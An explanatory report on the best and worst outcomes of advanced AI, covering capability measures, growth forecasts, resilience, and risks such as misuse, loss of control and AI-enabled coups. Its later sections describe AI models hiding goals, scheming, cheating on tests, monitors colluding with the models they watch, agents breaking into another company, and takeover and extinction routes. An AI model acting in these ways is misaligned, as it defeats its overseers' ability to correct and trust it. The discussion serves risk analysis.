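# Best and worst outcomes of advanced AI, and whether society is resilient enough to secure the good ones

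## What counts as advanced AI, a shock and resilience?

Advanced AI is a loose term for artificial intelligence that can do a wide range of intellectual work about as well as people can, or better. The most capable systems are general-purpose, so a single model can write code, answer medical questions and carry out tasks on a computer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews what these systems can do and what risks they pose, drawing on over 100 experts, with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Some people expect the technology to bring cures for major diseases and a far richer world, while others expect human extinction or a world that people no longer run. The outcome depends partly on the technology and partly on society, especially on whether hospitals, power grids and governments can keep working through a shock.

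### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, while AGI and superintelligence are defined by their level of ability. A system could match a good accountant, lawyer and chemist and still change little for years, because firms reorganise slowly and regulators take their time. Conversely, a handful of narrower systems that excel at chemistry and chip design but can't run a shop might remake the economy without any of them counting as AGI.

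A forecast date for AGI is only as clear as the words "skilled" and "nearly all" in the definition. If a system does 95% of the tasks in an office job, a forecaster who counts tasks will say that AGI has nearly arrived. One who asks whether a firm could leave the job to the system may say that AGI is nowhere close, since the last 5% can hold up everything else. People already disagree about whether AGI arrived in 2026, so a bet on that year could be settled either way. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and announced the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). In November the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index,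 met its standard for an employee.

Estimates of risk have the same problem. "A 10% chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives" is a much more alarming claim if AGI means a system as capable as a competent office worker than if it means something close to superintelligence. Experts who give different numbers may agree about the risk but define AGI differently.

### What AI can do at the end of November 2026

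The three big American developers released new top models within ten days of each other in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three Gemini 4 models from Google between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi notes that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used overall score, but only at its maximum setting; one setting lower, the leaders tie. He finds that Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wanted. In *AI #196*, he passes on a claim that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in a form that a computer can check line by line. Mathematicians who had no part in the work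 should check the proof before the claim is accepted.

The usual yardstick for what a model can do unaided is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. They first timed people with relevant expertise on a large collection of tasks. METR then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form the curve is

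P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the model's horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the formula gives one half. For 80% success the term (t/h)^b has to shrink to a quarter, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% one. A horizon of four hours, then, describes the difficulty of the tasks and not how long the model runs.

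In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon on METR's original chart had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the recent doubling time at four months. METR's latest update came out on 20 November, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. They tried longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but the models' judgement lags. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because reinforcement learning rewards a model for success, which works well where a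 computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, but badly where nobody knows for months whether a choice was wise.

The growth rate of the time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the error range for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, runs from 5 to 66 hours. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how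 difficulty for AI rises with human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A more damaging criticism is that the test looks nothing like real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares estimates based on METR's benchmark with data OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some gap was expected because METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. The OpenAI figure is also rough because it includes Naam's own upward correction for ambiguous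 requests and broken tools, though only a very large error would close a thirtyfold gap.

Forecasters also watch how much AI research AI now does, because systems that speed up their own development would bring every later milestone forward. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks the company's agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Because these are success rates on tasks of a given length, they don't show that AI does nearly half of OpenAI's research, and OpenAI itself describes humans as central. However, the company's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra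 and Sol*, rates the new Astra as its first public release to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement on its internal risk scale.

Four METR researchers had rare inside access to Anthropic for 11 weeks, and on 5 November METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have moved at around 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.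 The two views may be compatible, since money also buys people and data. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The speed-up is probably real, but its size is uncertain, as is whether it extends to work that nobody can easily check.

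### Global and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is severe worldwide harm from which recovery is possible. Studies use different thresholds. Some require millions of deaths and others the deaths of a tenth of humanity, so a probability of "global catastrophe" means little without the threshold. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

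An existential catastrophe differs from other disasters in that people can't recover from it, whatever the death toll. The Black Death killed roughly a third of Europe's population or more, and Europe recovered. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow might kill comparatively few people and still be an existential catastrophe. This would be an example of lock-in, where a state of affairs becomes very hard to change for a very long time. (Lock-in can also be good, as with a lasting ban on slavery.) Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them, may or may not be an existential catastrophe. If engineers regain control after a month, it is at worst a recoverable disaster. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their labour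 and judgement, is harder to classify, because there may be no single day on which recovery becomes impossible.

The test's main weakness is that nobody can apply it with certainty in advance. Reasonable people disagree about whether the survivors of a nuclear war would rebuild an industrial society in two centuries or never, and an estimate of existential risk includes a guess about this. The guess also affects the break-even risk, which is the largest chance of catastrophe worth accepting for AI's benefits under a stated criterion. The break-even risk will usually be much lower for a catastrophe that allows no second attempt.

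### Resilience

A shock is an event or fast change that disrupts the systems a society depends on. A change is fast if it happens in less time than people need to adjust. For example, the loss of a trade over three years is a shock, but over forty years most of its workers would retire before it disappeared.

Societal resilience, in the definition that Bengio and colleagues use, is the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. A hospital in a power cut needs all four:

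- **Resist:** the hospital has two separate connections to the grid, so when one line fails the lights stay on.
- **Absorb:** both lines fail. Batteries keep the ventilators going until the diesel generators start, and surgeons postpone whatever can wait. The hospital does less, but patients on life support survive.
- **Recover:** the power returns, and staff refill the fuel tanks and work through the postponed operations.
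- **Adapt:** a review finds that the generators sit in a basement that floods, and the hospital moves them upstairs.

A hospital may be strong in some of these four abilities and weak in others. If it has excellent generators but never reviews what went wrong, the same failure will happen again. Scoring a whole country on all four is much harder than scoring one hospital.

RAND (2026), an American policy research institute, proposes resilience as the central goal of AI policy in *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*. It starts from the observation that leading experts disagree strongly about how fast AI will progress, how fast it should, and what to do about it. Resilience is appealing in that situation because it doesn't require predicting exactly what will go wrong. A hospital's backup generator, for example, works whether a storm or a hacker cut the power. Bengio and colleagues call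 the difficulty of making policy under this uncertainty an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or may leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

But a generator is no use to a hospital that has burned down. Recovery and adaptation both require somebody left, with enough knowledge and enough power over events to do the recovering. So it helps to split the chance of an existential catastrophe in two:

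P(existential) = P(survivable disaster) × P(recovery fails) + P(no recovery possible from the start)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a survivable disaster is 10%, the chance that recovery then fails is 5%, and the chance of a disaster that rules out recovery from the start is 2%. The total chance of a disaster without recovery is then 2.5%. Halving the chance that recovery fails lowers the total only to 2.25%, because only prevention can reduce the 2%. Prevention here includes the "resist" part of resilience, such as defences that stop a dangerous AI system from getting weapons or money. People who think most of the danger comes from disasters that rule out recovery should find RAND's proposal insufficient, while those who think it comes from failed recovery after survivable disasters should find it attractive.

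### Two kinds of shock

AI raises two questions about resilience, and a society could do well on one and badly on the other. The first is how well it withstands shocks that AI causes. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and each can produce shocks. A criminal could use a model to attack the grid, an AI system could fail in a way its operators can't stop, or automation could quickly eliminate the jobs in a profession. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, was an early example.

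The other question is how well a society withstands pandemics, climate disasters and wars that would happen even without AI, but that arrive while AI is changing that society. Responding to them draws on the same budgets, officials and public patience as responding to AI. They may also form a compound shock, meaning two or more shocks whose effects overlap before recovery from the first is complete. Suppose our hospital loses its records to an AI-assisted cyberattack in June and its power to a heatwave in July. It might have coped with either alone. AI can reduce the harm from the power cut, for example by helping engineers find the fault in the grid, or increase it, if staff have come to depend on software that fails with the power.

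Some shocks belong to both categories. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help novices make biological weapons. An outbreak that began with such help would be a shock caused by AI, but the doctors treating it would need the same wards, vaccines and public trust as in any other pandemic.

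## What would the best outcomes be, and what do they require?

The most hopeful forecasts of advanced AI describe a world with little disease, far less poverty and no need for anyone to work. Most of these forecasts depend on AI speeding up research. If AI makes skilled thinking cheap, scientists can try more ideas, the good ones improve health and raise output, and some of the extra output funds more research. People who accept this mechanism still disagree enormously about how large its effect would be, mainly because they disagree about how much the slow steps, such as clinical trials and construction, would hold back the fast ones.

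### A century of medicine in a decade

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is the best-known account of these hopes. He wrote it as chief executive of Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the technology, though he has also worked in biology and neuroscience. The essay starts from "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI and uses for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He described this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

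He guesses that within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, biology and medicine would make the progress that human scientists would otherwise have made in 50 to 100. Doctors could then prevent or cure most diseases, including most mental illness. He calls another doubling of life expectancy, to 150, "on trend", because it rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century. This is the weakest part of the forecast, because much of the first doubling came from saving infants and children, a gain that can't be repeated. Another doubling would require slowing ageing.

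Amodei's argument for a tenfold speed-up is better. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He thinks more talent would produce many more of these discoveries. The same few researchers often make several, which suggests skill rather than luck. The discoveries also tend to come late. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. But discoveries look overdue in hindsight, and researchers may have spent some of those 25 years waiting for other tools, such as cheap DNA sequencing.

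### How slow work limits the gain

Suppose AI makes a share p of research k times faster and leaves the rest alone. The whole then speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster and the other 10% no faster, the whole project goes 1/(0.1 + 0.9/100), or about 9.2, times faster. A ten-year project with nine years of analysis and one year of patient trials would take a year and a month.

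Faster AI barely helps after that. If it did the analysis 1,000 times faster, the speed-up would rise only to 9.9, and faster analysis alone could never raise it past 10. Cutting the trials to six months instead would raise it to about 17.

Amodei's tenfold forecast therefore implies that no more than about a tenth of the work in biology stays at its old pace. That would be hard to achieve, since cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months and human trials take years. Amodei acknowledges this but argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and researchers need many patients to tell a small benefit from chance. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with five times the effect needs about a twenty-fifth as many. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 worked so well that regulators approved them in nine months.

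He also points out that laboratories can pursue many discoveries at once. The formula describes a single project whose steps follow one another, but a thousand such projects could run side by side. Amodei is therefore open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, however many laboratories there are.

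Neither argument helps much with ageing. A trial that measures whether a drug adds 50 years to people's lives takes decades, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result. Amodei concedes that scientists might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years without yet knowing it.

### From faster research to economic growth

Economists apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They call the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what would happen if AI did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, then GDP grows by the factor

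(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 1/2, this reduces to 1/(1 − s), which is also the limit in the research example when AI becomes infinitely fast. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%.

Jones and Tonetti's preferred value for σ is 0.3, and they take cognitive labour to be a third of GDP. With these values, automating all cognitive labour perfectly would raise GDP by only about 19% if the replaced workers stayed idle. If they all moved into the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, the gain would be nearly 80%. Many would be less productive in the new work, so the realistic gain is probably somewhere between 19% and 80%. If σ were 3/4, GDP would more than triple even with the replaced workers idle.

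For growth over time, Jones and Tonetti let machines keep improving and take over more tasks, including research. In one version machines improve relative to workers at the rate seen across American private business since 1950. Growth then reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (Nobody expects infinite income. It means that the model no longer applies.)

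Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over. When they halve ChatGPT's estimates, the minimum rate at which machines pull ahead of workers in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Because the forecast depends so much on this rate, the rate ought to be estimated from better data.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to economists' belief in weak links. Bayesian Investor, an optimist, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expecting automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

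The historical record supports the economists. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an article by Jones, who notes that average American income has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. Desktop computers are now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but their users' productivity has risen far less. However, none of those technologies could do most kinds of work, let alone design its own successor. The historical record is a good guide only for as long as people remain essential to some important tasks.

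### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from a Forecasting Research Institute project, reports a survey conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants forecast the American economy first without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, and then again assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress up to 2030.

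In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and shrinks years of research to months or days. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, against 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow. The median forecasts of annual GDP growth were:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
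|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' 3.5% is surprisingly low for a world in which machines outdo people at most work, since America grew by about 4% a year between 1951 and 1973 without such machines. Their most common explanation was that new technology spreads slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Even so, the extra growth would make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than in their overall forecast.

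The medians come with a lot of uncertainty. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist's range for the late 2040s ran from 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues also found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive, so better AI models alone won't settle the argument.

The survey is a weaker guide to expert opinion than its detail suggests. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only 147 (about 3%) finished. Only two economists in the final sample came from the group of Nobel laureates and other famous economists. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. The analysis corrects for these differences, but weighting can't show what the people who declined would have said.

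Other economists expect even less. Karger and colleagues report Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, the output that a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. That is less than 1% over a decade. The OECD's estimates for labour productivity range from 0.4 to 1.3 points a year, and the top of that range would add about 14% over ten years. Acemoglu argued in 2024 that most tasks exposed to AI were either low in value or beyond what it could do reliably. His second point is much less convincing now, because the length of task that models can complete has grown quickly since then.

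At the other end, Erdil and Besiroglu, whose work Karger and colleagues also review, put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if somebody builds AI that can broadly replace human labour.

GDP may also be the wrong measure of the best outcomes. Conversable Economist suggests that gains in health could matter more to people than gains in output. A cheap pill that cured Alzheimer's would be one of the great achievements of the century, but it might lower GDP at first by shrinking the care industry.

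### Results so far

Mathematics should benefit early, because proving a theorem doesn't require clinical trials or building permits. A computer can check each line of a proof written in a formal language, but people still have to confirm that the statement it checked is the one they meant to prove. A developer's claim to have solved a famous problem is unverified until mathematicians outside the project have done this.

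AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei treats it as a proof of principle, though he admits that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. Knowing a protein's shape helps a chemist design a drug, but only a trial can show whether the drug helps patients. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that AI can transform one step of research, but Amodei's forecast depends on AI speeding up nearly all of them.

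AI has raised productivity inside firms, according to the research that Karger and colleagues review. Its effect on the whole economy is hard to separate from ordinary ups and downs. American GDP grew by about 2.4% a year between 2021 and 2025, and total factor productivity by about 1%, neither of which suggests a boom.

AI companies report much larger gains in their own research. In the best example, Anthropic now improves its models almost twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, by its own index. That is about a fifth of the tenfold speed-up that Amodei forecasts for biology, even though Anthropic is a leading developer in a field unusually well suited to AI. Under the bottleneck formula, doubling the pace requires speeding up at least half of the work, and a tenfold gain requires speeding up at least nine-tenths.

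### Life when no problem needs human labour

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do if humanity developed superintelligence safely, governed it well and made good use of the resulting wealth. Human effort would then serve no practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumental".

According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and would answer it with a culture of leisure, in which people learn to live well through art, sport, friendship and games. "Deep redundancy" is a harder problem because it extends to the things people do for themselves. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots conditioned the body overnight, or to study if AI could edit knowledge directly into the brain. The writer Chace notes in his account of the book that even parenting could become redundant if robots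 were better at it.

People who could edit their own minds might remove the despair. Bostrom's example of what could go wrong is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has rewired himself to delight in carving chair legs. He has made hundreds of thousands of them without ever feeling bored, though his life is extremely boring.

Bostrom is still optimistic. He says AI could design challenges that stretch people, and a friend could give someone a purpose by wanting something only that person can provide. He also argues that loving what is good may be enough for a meaningful life, even for people who can no longer add to that good. Hammerton objects that Bostrom offers no way to weigh lost meaning against the extra pleasure and beauty, which readers would need to judge whether the exchange is worthwhile.

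Amodei worries less about meaning, because most people aren't the best in the world at anything and it doesn't seem to bother them much. He finds it harder to say how people will get an income once their labour has no market value, and suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer.

### What the good outcomes depend on

These futures require AI that people can control, widely shared gains, peace, and institutions that work. If each had an independent 80% chance, the chance of getting all four would be only 41%. In practice they aren't independent, since good institutions make peace and fair distribution more likely. A partial success, such as a world that cured most cancers but stayed very unequal, would still be worth a great deal.

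Bostrom starts by assuming that people have control, and Amodei describes what happens if everything goes right. Neither tries to show that people will keep control, so neither work is evidence that they will.

Distribution is a separate problem from growth. Amodei puts income per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Even at an extraordinary 20% growth a year, the region would need about 20 years to reach America's present level. He is more confident that new medicines will reach poor countries than that wealth will, partly because corruption and weak institutions hinder economic growth more than the delivery of vaccines. Rich countries have a distribution problem too. Karger and colleagues describe a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute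 the gains.

Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI favours peace or democracy, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He wants a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI, deny its rivals advanced chips, build military superiority and then share the benefits with countries that support it. The plan requires the leading countries to stay democratic and generous after they become too strong for anyone to resist. It also gives their rivals a motive to race, or to strike before the gap becomes permanent.

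Some AI safety researchers hope for a path that depends less on one side winning. Many agreements that would benefit everyone never happen because it takes too much effort to find partners, bargain and check that they keep their word. AI could make this easier by negotiating on people's behalf and by helping countries verify each other's claims, for example that a new weapons system can only be used for defense. Groups of people and AI systems could then reach more agreements and spend some of the gains on shared protection, such as secure software and early detection of outbreaks. As a group became safer and richer, outsiders would have more reason to join it than to attack it.

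This path assumes that AI progress stays fairly gradual, that nobody gets far ahead and that most AI systems are trustworthy partners. It also requires that defence not take far more resources than attack. Otherwise, the group will use everything it has on protection and have nothing left to attract new members. Bargaining also doesn't make the result fair, because those who start with more usually get more.

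Institutions have to deliver the benefits, by running trials and training nurses, and protect the systems that everything else relies on. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while speeding up its risks. Growth takes off only after an economy has automated nearly all of its weak links, but an attacker can do harm by breaking just one. Someone using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory could do enormous damage long before AI makes anyone much richer.

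## What would the worst outcomes be, and how could they come about?

The worst outcomes people fear from advanced AI are human extinction, a permanent loss of human control over the future, and vast suffering that nobody can end. Each would take several steps. If a disaster requires five steps, and each has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the disaster has about a 3% chance overall. Lowering just one of those chances to 5% would reduce the total to about 0.3%, so most disputes are about the step least likely to happen.

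Barak (2026), a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, imagines in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that the arrival of AGI goes terribly wrong in the next decade or so, and asks why. He describes five overlapping families of scenarios. In four of them, something identifiable goes wrong: people use AI to cause a catastrophe, AI escapes control, a few people take over a democracy, or authoritarian countries come to dominate democratic ones. The fifth is the "hot mess", a disaster with many causes, which he thinks is the most likely if things do end badly.

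Measures that reduce one risk can increase another. Restricting the best models to governments and a few trusted companies makes misuse harder, but it also makes it easier for them to seize power.

### Catastrophic misuse

Misuse of AI can end in catastrophe only if someone wants to cause one, AI gives them something they lacked, and their attack gets past the defences. AI mostly provides knowledge, so the added danger depends on whether a lack of knowledge was holding attackers back.

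In cyberattacks it often was, because an attacker needs little more than skill and a computer. Barak still expects AI to help defenders more in the end. Much software is insecure because companies would rather pay programmers to add features than to fix bugs, and many hospitals and city halls can't afford security staff. Cheap AI programmers would help with both problems. In the short run, though, attackers may adopt the new tools first, and even one crude attack can be expensive. WannaCry cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, according to *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025). Barak's argument is also stronger for software that somebody maintains than for old hospital equipment that nobody can update.

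Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks are much rarer, because attackers also have to obtain materials, make a weapon and deliver it without being caught. Barak thinks biological weapons depend most on information, since the materials and equipment may be within reach of many people. He is less sure that defenders have the advantage here. Freely available models keep improving, so he sees refusals by AI models as a way to gain time for early detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines and screening of DNA orders.

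AI could raise the danger even if nearly every attempt failed. If n groups try independently and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each group independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% with ten groups and 63% with a thousand. Physical obstacles keep each group's chance low, but easy access to expert advice could raise both that chance and the number of groups.

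### Loss of control

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces the classic argument for loss of control to two ideas. One is that a system can be extremely intelligent and have any goal at all, including a pointless one. The other is that almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself and gather resources. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligence told to make paperclips kills people so that they can't switch it off, then turns their bodies into paperclips. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, imagined a machine that takes over the Earth's resources to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. (If the proof claimed in November 2026 holds up, AI has helped solve that very problem without taking over anything.)

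For this to happen, developers must first build a system with a lasting goal that people don't share. The system must then hide that goal during training and testing, gain enough power to resist correction, and keep that power. Barak doubts that a system would hide its goal this way. Current models lie, cheat and break rules, but their failures stay close to the task. A model told to repair a program may cheat on the test that checks the repair, but it doesn't pretend to repair the program while pursuing an unrelated plan. Barak calls this "bounded misalignment". The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would fit this description if they were only taking their assigned task too far.

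If misalignment is bounded, developers can use AI models to monitor other AI models. If three monitors each independently missed a tenth of violations, together they would miss only one in a thousand. But if they colluded with the model they were monitoring, they could miss every violation.

Some people answer that models may already be scheming too well for anyone to notice. Barak accepts that scheming is hard to test for and will get harder as models become more aware of their situation. He wants developers to monitor models throughout training to catch scheming while the models are still bad at it. This is sensible, but it works only if models learn to scheme before they can hide it.

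Barak also compares two well-known takeover stories. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a single AI escapes and creates a virus so that desperate people will give it computing power to find a cure. He finds *AI 2027* much more realistic. In that scenario, each system helps to build and align the next, until an untrustworthy one makes its successor worse.

Small differences compound in such a chain. If each generation multiplied some measure of misalignment by 1.1, it would be nearly seven times as large after 20 generations, while multiplying by 0.9 would shrink it to about an eighth. Barak thinks misalignment will either grow or shrink, because staying exactly constant would take an unlikely balance. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink with enough effort and investment, though he admits that nobody has shown this yet.

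### How hard would extinction be?

An AI system that escaped control would still need a way to kill everyone. RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether AI could do this, leaving aside whether it would try. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American, Vermeer (2025) calls the murderous rogue AI a "sci-fi cliché", but he and his RAND colleagues took the idea seriously enough to test it. They started from the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread for AI to kill them all, then looked for a scenario that would disprove it.

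- **Nuclear war:** the world has more than 12,000 warheads. The team concluded that launching all of them would probably still leave survivors, despite the fallout and the cold caused by soot blocking the sun.
- **Engineered pathogens:** a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive, some of them in places it might never reach. An AI would need some way to kill the survivors too. The team thought this extremely difficult but couldn't rule it out.
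- **Geoengineering:** this means deliberately altering the climate. Ordinary global warming would leave some of the planet habitable, but industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. Enough of them could make the whole Earth too hot for people, so the team couldn't rule this out either. An AI would have to run a huge manufacturing effort without anyone stopping it.

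The AI would also need the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary machinery, and enough skill at deception to get people's help and avoid detection. It would then have to keep itself running without people to maintain the power stations. The Sociable, a technology news site, reports the conclusion that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. It could still do great damage if people programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems, and let it make decisions.

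The study supports a common objection to takeover stories, that intelligence isn't unlimited power. Even a brilliant plan needs factories, shipments and time, and each gives people a chance to notice. The usual reply is that a large enough gap in intelligence changes the contest. Barak, who describes attack and defence as a game, notes that a much cleverer player could predict its opponent's strategy and use moves the opponent doesn't know exist. Human researchers can't list those moves, so their failure to find an easy route to extinction is only modest evidence that there isn't one. Their findings about physical scale are more reliable, because greater intelligence doesn't change how remote an island is.

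Bales replies that the objection assumes AI would be seizing power from a functioning society. If companies and armies had already handed most decisions to AI, a takeover would require much less ability, and people would be worse at noticing and resisting it. He also compares his work to that of NASA engineers, who study how a mission could fail without first proving that it will. The comparison is a fair answer to people who dismiss the subject as science fiction, but it only justifies studying a scenario and doesn't show how probable that scenario is.

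RAND's focus on extinction also leaves out existential catastrophes that people would survive, such as a permanent loss of control.

### Seizure of power by a few people

Coups have always needed many helpers. A president who cancels an election needs soldiers to clear the streets and officials to keep the ministries running, and any of them can refuse. Davidson and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this check by doing the helpers' work. The heads of a government or an AI company could build systems that obey them personally, whatever the law requires. An insider could secretly build the same personal loyalty into a system, which could pass it on to the successors it helps build. A small group could also keep for itself the models best at strategy and hacking, so that nobody else could match it.

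A democracy could also decay without a coup. Barak worries that AI systems doing the work of tax officials would never leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to go after its opponents. American laws weren't written for AI that can identify anonymous people or make millions of high-stakes decisions. The legislature and the courts are also adopting AI more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check.

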